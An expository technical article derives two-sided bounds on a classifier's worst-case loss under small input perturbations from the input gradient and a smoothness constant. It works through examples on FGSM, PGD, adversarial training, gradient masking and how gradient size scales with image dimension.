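# Bounding the worst-case loss under small input perturbations with a gradient and a smoothness constant

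## Worst-case loss, input gradients and perturbation budgets

A small, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person sees no difference between the two versions. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The worst-case harm is the largest increase in the model's error that any change available to the attacker can cause. Finding this maximum exactly usually takes too much computation for a neural network. An inequality from elementary calculus gives upper and lower bounds on it, using the slope of the error at the unaltered input and a constant that limits how quickly the slope changes.

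### The worst-case loss

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. The cross-entropy loss ℓ(x) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.1 gives 2.303. The correct label and the classifier's weights stay fixed while the attacker changes the input, so the loss depends only on the input.

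Now let the attacker add a perturbation δ to the input, provided that its size ‖δ‖ does not exceed a perturbation budget ε. The worst-case loss is the largest value the attacker can reach:

M(ε) = max ℓ(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

With no budget, M(0) is just the clean loss ℓ(x), and a larger budget can only raise M. An upper limit on M(ε) is worth having because it can settle the classifier's decision. If M(ε) is below 0.693, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability at every point within the budget, and no allowed perturbation changes the answer. (The converse fails. With ten classes, the correct one can win with much less than half.)

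*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines both attack and defence in terms of this maximum. Attacking a network means searching for the maximum, and defending it means choosing weights that keep the maximum low. Running the network once on any perturbation within the budget gives a lower bound on M(ε). An upper bound is harder to establish because it must hold for infinitely many perturbations, and the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, so reaching the top of one does not rule out a higher one elsewhere.

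*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z). A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of the input space, so the obvious exact approach is to check every region. However, a single hidden layer of 100 units with ten inputs can produce about 19 trillion regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

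Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact method runs in polynomial expected time on every network after small random noise is added to its weights. The difficulty therefore isn't limited to networks with finely balanced weights that a little noise would disrupt. The theorem covers worst-case starting networks and leaves open how hard typical trained ones are to verify. Exact tools for trained networks keep improving, but scaling becomes a challenge at a few million neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), and difficult cases often remain out of reach of a reasonable computing budget, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

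### Measuring the size of a change

A budget limits the size of a perturbation δ, so defining one requires choosing how to measure size. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are the most common choices in the literature. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so one step is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a much larger budget of 0.3 for MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white.

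A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. Moving every coordinate by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 length of only 1, but it is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can therefore make many faint changes, while one with an ℓ2 budget may concentrate larger changes on a few coordinates. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that neither norm models human perception perfectly, but each defines the attacker's power explicitly.

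### The gradient and the best linear attack

The input gradient g is the list of the d partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the input coordinates, taken at the clean input. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights, but the same procedure, backpropagation, computes both, and g costs little more than an ordinary run of the network. The first-order Taylor expansion uses g to predict the loss nearby:

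ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩ + R(δ).

Here ⟨g, δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching components of g and δ. The remainder R(δ) is the error in the linear prediction. Leaving it out replaces the attacker's hard problem with the easier one of making ⟨g, δ⟩ as large as the budget permits.

Take an "image" of three pixels with gradient g = (2, −3, 6) and a budget of ε = 0.1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can change by up to 0.1, regardless of how much the others change. The attacker should therefore change every pixel by the full 0.1, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The best choice is δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), or ε·sign(g) in general, and it raises the predicted loss by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1. This increase equals ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

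An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation to ε = 0.1, so (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.173, is no longer allowed. Changing only the third pixel, where the slope is steepest, gains 0.6. The attacker gains more by changing all three pixels in proportion to the gradient. The gradient has length ‖g‖₂ = √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, so this perturbation is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, roughly (0.029, −0.043, 0.086), and it gains ε‖g‖₂ = 0.7. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other perturbation of the same length gains more.

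Both cases fit one definition. For any norm on perturbations, the dual norm ‖g‖∗ is the number for which the largest value of ⟨g, δ⟩ within the budget equals ε‖g‖∗. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, state the rule for the whole family of ℓp norms: the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Adding the gain to the clean loss gives the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss,

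ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗.

If the three-pixel classifier starts with a loss of 0.1, the estimated worst-case loss is 1.2 for the ℓ∞ attacker and 0.8 for the ℓ2 attacker. If the linear prediction holds, the probability of the correct class falls from about 90% to about 30% under the ℓ∞ attack and about 45% under the ℓ2 attack.

### Curvature and the smoothness constant

The prediction is accurate only to the extent that the gradient stays close to its value at x across the region the attacker can reach. Where second derivatives exist, the Hessian matrix H describes how the gradient changes, which is generally called curvature. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of the gradient changes as the j-th coordinate of the input moves. H has nine entries for a three-pixel input and about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image, so practical methods mostly work with products of H and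 a vector, without writing out the matrix.

To bound the worst-case loss one needs a single number that limits the curvature everywhere within the budget. The smoothness constant β is a number for which

‖∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v)‖∗ ≤ β‖u − v‖

holds for all inputs u and v in that region, where ∇ℓ(u) is the input gradient taken at u. In words, moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr, with the distance measured in the attacker's norm and the change in its dual. Sinha and colleagues use this dual-norm form. Suppose that β = 20 for the three-pixel classifier under ℓ∞. A perturbation of size 0.1 can then change the gradient's components by at most 2 in total, so (2, −3, 6) might become (2, −3, 4) or (1, −2, 6), but never (2, −3, 3).

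Under ℓ2, if the Hessian H exists throughout the region, the smallest valid β is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H anywhere in that region. A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient jumps, and no finite β holds across a jump. The smoothness constant β differs from the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which limits how fast the loss itself changes. For example, a steep linear loss has a large Lipschitz constant but a β of zero.

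The choice of norm matters even more for β than for the gradient, and a published smoothness constant is of little use unless the reader knows which norm it refers to. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) contains a version of the bound in which β is defined for ℓ2 but the attacker's budget is defined for ℓ∞. This mismatch multiplies the error term by d, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

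### Attacks, adversarial training and masked gradients

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the best linear attack under ℓ∞ as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient g once and moves x to x + ε·sign(g). For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation because the loss is a monotonic function of a linear score. For deep networks it only approximates the worst case, but it often still does serious damage. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits.

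Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient at each, so it can adjust as the gradient changes. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point, which under ℓ∞ means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Pang and colleagues compared the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist them. At ε = 0.031, the network classified 59.7% of images correctly under FGSM, 54.0% under 20 steps of PGD and 51.6% under 500 steps. Each attack gives only a lower bound on M(ε), and these results show that the single-step bound was too low an estimate of the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient-based search rarely misses a much higher peak, though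 it cannot exclude an isolated one.

Adversarial training defends a network by perturbing the current examples with an attack at each training step, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM-perturbed digits, which cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Training minimises the average loss that the attack reaches, which is only a lower bound on the intended objective, the average of M(ε) over the training data. A weak attack during training can therefore leave the true maximum high.

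Training can also make the gradient less useful without removing the vulnerability. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this as gradient masking: harmful perturbations still exist nearby, but the gradient no longer points usefully towards them. In an extreme case, a classifier is so confident that the computed probability of the correct class rounds to 1. The loss and gradient are then both zero, so the first-order estimate predicts no increase in loss at any budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The warning signs they list include a single-step attack that outperforms a multi-step one, and random guessing that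 finds adversarial examples where gradient-based search finds none.

### The inequality and three ways to use it

If the loss has smoothness constant β throughout the region within the budget, then

| M(ε) − (ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗) | ≤ βε²/2.

The worst-case loss is within βε²/2 of the first-order estimate because |R(δ)|, the size of the remainder, never exceeds that amount. The result is standard calculus, and researchers keep rederiving it for new purposes. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use the bound on the remainder to justify a method for producing cleaner explanations of image classifiers, and *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) includes an ℓ2 version to support a method for selecting input features.

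Researchers agree on the inequality but differ over which part of it to focus on. Some want to control the gradient, because at small budgets the term ε‖g‖∗ outweighs the curvature term, which shrinks with ε². Others put more weight on controlling the curvature, because a small gradient at x guarantees little if the slope can steepen a short distance away, as in gradient masking. A third group wants to prove a value for β, because an estimated β yields only an estimate of the worst-case loss, whereas a proved one can yield a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation changes the model's decision. These approaches overlap a good deal in practice. For example, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) argues for penalising large gradients, using a bound that also needs a limit on the first-order error.

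## The two-sided bound and how its gap grows

The proof of the two-sided bound adds up the changes in the slope of the loss between the clean input and the perturbed one.

### From the gradient to the loss

Fix a perturbation δ and move from x to x + δ in a straight line, so that at time t, between 0 and 1, the input is x + tδ. By the chain rule, the loss at that moment changes at the rate ⟨∇ℓ(x + tδ), δ⟩. Integrating this rate over the path gives the exact change in the loss:

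ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇ℓ(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

The linear prediction uses the starting gradient g for the whole path. Subtracting ⟨g, δ⟩ from both sides therefore leaves the remainder:

R(δ) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇ℓ(x + tδ) − g, δ⟩ dt.

From the definition of the dual norm, ⟨v, δ⟩ never exceeds ‖v‖∗‖δ‖ for any vector v. At time t the input lies a distance t‖δ‖ from x, so the gradient differs from g by at most βt‖δ‖ in the dual norm. The integrand is then at most βt‖δ‖² in size, and since the integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2,

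|R(δ)| ≤ β‖δ‖²/2.

The factor of 1/2 appears because the bound on the gradient's change grows linearly from zero along the path from the original input to the perturbed one, so its average is half its final value. *Adversarial LassoNet* gives this argument for the ℓ2 norm, and *On the Quality of First-Order Approximation of Functions with Hölder Continuous Gradient* (Berger, Absil and colleagues, 2020) states the result for any norm.

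To get from single perturbations to the worst case, take the upper end first. For every δ within the budget, ⟨g, δ⟩ is at most ε‖g‖∗ and the remainder is at most βε²/2, so no allowed input has a loss above ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + βε²/2. For the lower end, pick the perturbation of size ε that maximises ⟨g, δ⟩. The loss there is at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ − βε²/2, and M(ε) is at least as large as the loss at any allowed point. Together,

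ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ − βε²/2 ≤ M(ε) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + βε²/2.

Evaluating the network at the point used for the lower bound gives a loss at least as high as the formula does, but the formula is still useful for stating in advance what an attack must achieve. *PAD* (2023), for example, starts from the same quadratic bounds and derives a limit on how far an attack on a malware detector can fall short of the best possible attack.

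The proof uses the smoothness assumption only to compare the gradient at x with the gradient along the straight path from x to an allowed point. That path stays inside the ball of radius ε, so the bound still holds if the loss bends sharply outside the ball.

Where second derivatives exist, the Hessian gives the same result. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, write the change in the gradient as an integral of the Hessian and obtain an upper bound whose second-order term is ε²/2 times the largest Hessian norm in the ball. This norm is the largest value of ‖Hv‖∗ over vectors v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, prove that bounding this norm by β everywhere is equivalent to smoothness with constant β, whichever norm measures the perturbation.

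### How the gap depends on the budget

The two ends of the bound are βε² apart. Halving the budget cuts this gap to a quarter, while the linear gain ε‖g‖∗ only halves. Relative to the linear gain, the remainder is at most

βε/(2‖g‖∗),

so the estimate improves in relative terms as the budget shrinks.

Consider a loss with ℓ(x) = 0.3, ‖g‖∗ = 2 and β = 10. At ε = 0.1 the estimate is 0.5 and the remainder is at most 0.05, a quarter of the linear gain, so the worst-case loss lies between 0.45 and 0.55. At ε = 0.05 the estimate is 0.4 and the remainder is at most 0.0125, so the worst-case loss lies between 0.3875 and 0.4125. Halving ε therefore reduces the gap between the bounds from 0.1 to 0.025.

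These figures keep β fixed. The smallest valid β can fall when the ball shrinks, because a smaller ball may leave out the points where the loss curves most. If β falls, halving the budget cuts the gap to less than a quarter of its original size.

The ratio βε/(2‖g‖∗) also grows as ‖g‖∗ shrinks, so the estimate is less reliable in relative terms when the gradient is small. Even with a zero gradient, the worst-case loss can rise by as much as βε²/2.

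### An attacker who uses less than the full budget

At large enough budgets, the formula's lower bound is no better than the clean loss. In the same example, at ε = 0.4 it gives 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.3, which is the clean loss. At ε = 0.5 it gives 0.05, although an attacker can always keep the clean loss of 0.3 by leaving the input alone.

The trouble comes from assuming that the attacker spends the whole budget. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) makes a similar criticism of FGSM, which always perturbs by the fixed amount ε and so fails to explore the inside of the ball. Suppose instead that the attacker moves a distance r ≤ ε in the best linear direction. The loss is then at least

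ℓ(x) + r‖g‖∗ − βr²/2.

This expression rises until r = ‖g‖∗/β and falls afterwards. An attacker whose budget exceeds ‖g‖∗/β can stop there, so for such budgets the lower bound becomes

M(ε) ≥ ℓ(x) + ‖g‖∗²/(2β).

In the example, the switch comes at ε = 0.2, where the remainder could cancel half of the linear gain. For larger ε, the lower bound stays at 0.5, though the true maximum may be far higher. The upper bound keeps growing and reaches 1.9 at ε = 0.4, so the interval is wide for large budgets even after the correction.

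*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives the same term in a robustness analysis by optimising over the fraction of the budget that the attacker uses. Gong and colleagues replace the hard limit on perturbation size with a penalty for large perturbations. If the penalty is β‖δ‖²/2, the largest linearly predicted increase in loss, after subtracting the penalty, is again ‖g‖∗²/(2β).

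The term also appears in optimisation, where the aim is to lower a function. Balles and colleagues show that a step of length ‖g‖∗/β in the steepest downhill direction lowers a smooth function by at least ‖g‖∗²/(2β). This has an awkward consequence for classifiers, because a cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero. If the smoothness constant holds along that step, the guaranteed decrease cannot exceed the loss available at x, so

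β ≥ ‖g‖∗²/(2ℓ(x)).

A loss that is both low and steep must therefore curve sharply. The three-pixel classifier has a loss of 0.1 and a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of 11, so its smoothness constant under ℓ∞ must be at least 121/0.2 = 605. The value of 20 used to illustrate the definition of β is impossible for a cross-entropy loss this low. With β = 605 and ε = 0.1, the remainder can reach about 3.0, nearly three times the predicted gain of 1.1. The bounds then run from 0.2 to about 4.2, so the worst-case loss could be far from the estimate of 1.2.

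By the same reasoning, whenever the linear gain G = ε‖g‖∗ is at least twice the clean loss ℓ(x), the allowance βε²/2 for the remainder is at least G²/(4ℓ(x)). For example, if the estimated loss is five times the clean loss, G is 4ℓ(x) and the allowance is at least G. So for inputs that a network classifies with high confidence, the two-sided bound on the loss can be narrow only when the predicted rise is modest.

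### Why the bound cannot be narrower in general

Knowing only ℓ(x), ‖g‖∗ and β, nobody can improve either end of the bound for all smooth functions. A quadratic that bends in one direction is enough to show this. Choose a vector u with ‖u‖∗ = 1, write s = ⟨u, δ⟩, and let

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + as ± βs²/2, with a ≥ 0.

Under ℓ∞, for instance, u could have every coordinate equal to 1/d, which makes s the average change in pixel value. The gradient at x + δ is (a ± βs)u. Moving the input by r changes s by at most r and therefore changes the gradient by at most βr in the dual norm. So the function has smoothness constant β, and its gradient at x has dual norm a.

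Within the budget, s can take any value from −ε to ε. With the plus sign, the maximum is at s = ε and equals the upper bound, ℓ(x) + aε + βε²/2. With the minus sign, the maximum equals the corrected lower bound, which is ℓ(x) + aε − βε²/2 for budgets up to a/β and ℓ(x) + a²/(2β) for larger ones. The construction works in any norm.

For some functions, a constant smaller than β also bounds the remainder. Berger and colleagues compare β with L, the smallest constant for which the remainder never exceeds L‖δ‖²/2 in size from any starting point. The two are equal if the function is convex or the norm is Euclidean, as ℓ2 is. In other norms, L can be as small as β/2. Their example is x₁² − x₂² under ℓ∞. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the gradient by (2, −2), whose ℓ1 norm is 4, so β is at least 4, and 4 is enough. The bound with β then allows a remainder of 2ε², but the true remainder is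 δ₁² − δ₂², which never exceeds ε² in size because the upward bend in one coordinate partly cancels the downward bend in the other.

The same theorem shows that a quadratic error bound can hold at every input only if the loss is smooth. If the remainder around every point satisfies a quadratic bound with constant L, the gradient must satisfy the smoothness condition with a constant of at most 2L.

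### Convex losses and less smooth ones

A convex function never dips below its tangents. If the loss is convex in the input, the remainder R(δ) is zero or positive for every δ, so the worst-case loss never falls below the first-order estimate:

ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ ≤ M(ε) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + βε²/2.

This halves the gap and removes the need for the correction at large budgets. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex in the input. The loss of a deep network generally is not, so its first-order estimate can be too high or too low.

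Convexity is the extreme case of a more general asymmetry between the two ends of the worst-case bound. Berger and colleagues allow one constant for how far the function can rise above its linear prediction and another for how far it can fall below. The upper end depends only on the first constant and the lower end only on the second, so a defender who wants an upper bound can ignore any curvature that bends the loss downwards.

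Some losses have a gradient that varies continuously but too abruptly for any finite β. The Hölder condition covers many of them by replacing the distance with a power of the distance:

‖∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v)‖∗ ≤ β‖u − v‖^κ, with κ between 0 and 1.

The proof goes through with one change. At time t the gradient differs from g by at most βt^κ‖δ‖^κ, and the integral of t^κ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + κ). The remainder is therefore at most

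βε^(1+κ)/(1 + κ).

Setting κ = 1 recovers βε²/2. With κ = 1/2, the remainder is at most two thirds of βε^1.5, and halving the budget divides this bound by about 2.8 instead of 4. The units of β change with κ, so constants for different values of κ are not comparable. At κ = 0, the condition only limits the total change in the gradient, however close the two points are. The remainder can then reach βε, which shrinks at the same rate as the linear gain, so a smaller budget no longer reduces the estimate's relative error.

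Kinks, such as those of ReLU networks, fall under the case κ = 0. The smoothness assumption concerns the activation function's derivative, but *Adversarial LassoNet* counts ReLU as satisfying it because ReLU itself is Lipschitz.

### Changing the norm

Write β₂ for the smallest valid smoothness constant under ℓ2 and β∞ for the one under ℓ∞. Balles and colleagues show that

β₂ ≤ β∞ ≤ dβ₂.

The factor d comes from two conversions between norms. The ℓ1 norm of a change in the gradient is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is at most √d times its ℓ∞ norm. Multiplying the two factors of √d gives d.

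β∞ depends on the direction of the curvature as well as its size. Suppose the loss on a two-pixel image has a curvature of 10 in one direction and none in the perpendicular direction, so β₂ = 10. If the loss curves along a single pixel's axis, β∞ is also 10. If it curves along the diagonal, where both pixels brighten together, all four entries of the Hessian are 5. Changing both pixels by 1 then changes each of the gradient's two components by 10, and these changes add up to β∞ = 20.

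If an image has d coordinates and the loss curves only along a unit vector v, the ratio β∞/β₂ is the square of the ℓ1 norm of v. It ranges from 1, when v involves one pixel, to d, when v involves all of them equally. For a random direction it is close to 2d/π, or about 64% of the maximum. The ratio can also reach d when the loss curves along many directions, even if each involves only one pixel. According to Balles and colleagues, β∞ stays far below dβ₂ when the curved directions lie close to the coordinate axes and a few of them account for most of the curvature. The evidence they cite for both properties in neural networks concerns curvature with respect to the weights during training, so it does not show how the loss curves with respect to the pixels.

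The uncertainty is large at realistic sizes. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the gap β∞ε² could be anywhere from about 0.001β₂ to about 3.02β₂. Computing β∞ would remove this uncertainty, but the ℓ∞ norm is NP-hard to compute even for a single known Hessian, whereas the ℓ2 norm only requires the largest absolute eigenvalue.

The mixed-norm bound in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* avoids β∞ by allowing a remainder of β₂dε²/2, which is safe but assumes the worst case. The paper applies this bound to a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, with ε = 0.01. For Llama 2 7B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the gap is 0.41β₂, compared with 0.0001β₂ for an ℓ2 budget with the same ε.

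Changing the norm also affects the gradient term. ‖g‖₁ can be up to √d times ‖g‖₂, about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, and it comes close to this when the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels. The corrected lower bound uses the squared gradient norm, so a √d increase in that norm can offset a smoothness constant that is d times larger. The relative error βε/(2‖g‖∗) uses the norm without squaring it, so if β grows by its maximum factor of d and the gradient norm by √d, the relative error for the same ε is about 55 times larger under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2.

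### A classifier with a known worst case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst-case loss has an exact formula to compare with the bounds. The classifier multiplies the input by a vector of weights w and adds up the results. Its margin m is this score, counted as positive when it favours the correct class, and its logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). A perturbation within the budget can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖∗, so

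M(ε) = ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖∗)).

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this formula for ℓ∞ perturbations, where ‖w‖∗ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that multi-step attacks have no advantage over FGSM here, since FGSM is already exact.

With m = 2 and ‖w‖∗ = 5, the clean loss is ln(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.127, and the correct class has a probability of 88%. The loss falls at rate 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119 as the margin grows, so ‖g‖∗ = 5 × 0.119 = 0.596. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It never exceeds 1/4, so β = 5²/4 = 6.25 is valid everywhere. Yeh and colleagues obtain the same expression, ‖w‖²/4, for a one-layer network under ℓ2.

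| Budget ε | Lower bound for any smooth loss | First-order estimate | Exact worst-case loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.149 | 0.157 | 0.160 | 0.165 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.187 | 0.201 | 0.218 |
| 0.2 | 0.155 | 0.246 | 0.313 | 0.371 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.425 | 0.974 | 1.206 |

The general lower bound stops rising at ε = 0.095, where the perturbation it assumes stops growing. Since this loss is convex, the first-order estimate is also a valid lower bound, and a much tighter one.

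The estimate is close to the exact value at ε = 0.1 but less than half of it at ε = 0.5. The estimated loss of 0.425 would leave the correct class with a probability of 65%, but the attack actually reduces it to 38% and flips the decision. The estimate is too low because the dual norm of the gradient grows from 0.596 to 3.11 as the margin falls from 2 to −0.5. The upper bound of 1.206 allows for this growth and correctly indicates that the decision may flip.

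The upper bound is loose partly because it uses a smoothness constant that is valid everywhere. With ε = 0.1, the margin stays between 1.5 and 2.5, where p(1 − p) is at most 0.149. The smoothness constant within the ball is therefore 3.73 instead of 6.25, which lowers the upper bound from 0.218 to 0.205. The exact value is 0.201. At ε = 0.5, the local constant is the same as the global one, because the ball includes inputs with a margin of zero, where the curvature reaches its maximum.

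Another way to improve the bound is to bound the score before computing the loss. The proof by Yeh and colleagues first uses the score's gradient and Hessian to limit how far the attacker can move the score, then puts the result into the logistic loss. A linear score has no curvature, so for this classifier that step gives the exact worst-case loss at every budget. They then simplify the result using the fact that the logistic loss never changes faster than the score, which gives a looser bound of 0.127 + 5ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.627, almost three times the ordinary upper bound of 0.218. Unlike a low cross-entropy loss, the score can also be steep and smooth at once, because it can go below zero. In a deep network the score is curved too, which limits how tight the result can be.

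## The view that the size of the gradient decides vulnerability

The linear gain ε‖g‖∗ can be large even when no single pixel changes visibly. Some researchers think this largely explains adversarial examples. In their view, the loss is close to linear over the distances an attacker can move the input, so the linear gain accounts for most of the increase in loss and curvature adds only a correction.

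### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Earlier explanations had attributed them to the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps made worse by overfitting. Take a linear score with n weights of average absolute value m, and let the attacker move every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score changes by ε‖w‖₁ = εmn. This change grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

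Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move the score by 0.96 by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3072, or about 55. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still misclassify images under an attack of the same size.

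A model doesn't have to be deep to be vulnerable to small perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks share this weakness because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. They also moved one digit steadily along the FGSM direction and recorded a deep network's score for each class. The scores were piecewise linear, and the network's answers stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions, since a straight path would keep passing in and out of tiny isolated pockets.

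The linear explanation also explains why different models make the same mistakes, since models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time in the same comparison.

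Relying on many small weights can make a classifier more accurate. Zhao describes data with many features that each carry a weak signal about the class. Suppose there are 2,500 of them, each with a mean of +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the wrong class only about 3 times in 10 million. An attacker can reverse the average signal by shifting every feature 0.2 toward the other class, which is only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The classifier is then almost always wrong.

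### How the gradient grows with the number of pixels

The estimate εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight m stays the same. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that m shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because standard initialisation gives smaller weights to units with more inputs to keep signals from exploding or dying out in the network. With d inputs, the typical weight has size 1/√d, so the sizes of d weights add up to about √d. Enlarging an image from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels multiplies d by 64, so the linear gain grows eightfold.

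The paper defines adversarial vulnerability as the probability, over inputs, that some perturbation within the budget ε changes the decision, and adversarial damage as the average increase in loss under attack. To first order, the damage is ε times the average dual norm of the input gradient. The paper's title refers to this first-order part of the vulnerability.

The √d growth doesn't depend on the choice of norm if the change per pixel stays the same. Under ℓ∞, ε is fixed and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows with √d. Under ℓ2, the length of the gradient is constant, but ε must grow with √d to change every pixel by a fixed amount.

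Their main theorem extends the result from one layer to deep ReLU networks. The derivative of an output score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths that connect the pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if one of its ReLUs is off. The analysis then finds the average squared derivative in three steps:

- He initialisation, a standard method, gives each weight a variance of 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit. Since half the ReLUs are on, each unit along a path contributes a factor of 2/k × 1/2 = 1/k.
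- Products of two different paths average to zero because the weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated.
- In a fully connected network, the number of paths from a pixel is the product of the hidden layers' widths. This cancels every factor of 1/k except the first layer's, which is 1/d.

The typical derivative is therefore 1/√d, whatever the network's depth and width. Besides random weights, the theorem assumes that each ReLU is on half the time independently of the weights, and that every pixel has the same pattern of paths to the output. Convolutional networks meet the last condition except near the edges of the image. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

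Average pooling also changes the result, because a pooling unit gives each of its k inputs a fixed weight of 1/k. This is smaller than the usual 1/√k, so the theory predicts smaller gradients. In experiments, networks with average pooling were harder to attack, but by less than predicted, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger than at initialisation.

### Measurements on trained networks

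Training breaks the theorem's assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested its predictions on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, then trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size, using PGD adversarial training of varying strength. Copying pixels adds no information, and a network that averaged the copies would have the same ℓ1 gradient norm at every size. But on test images, the trained networks' gradient norms grew in proportion to √d and their vulnerability rose too, while their clean accuracy was the same at every size. Stronger adversarial training flattened the growth, but accuracy had started to fall by the time the growth had nearly disappeared.

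Even without adversarial training, the gradients on the training images shrank during training and ended up independent of image size. The √d growth reappeared on images the networks had not seen, so measuring gradients only on the training data would have missed it.

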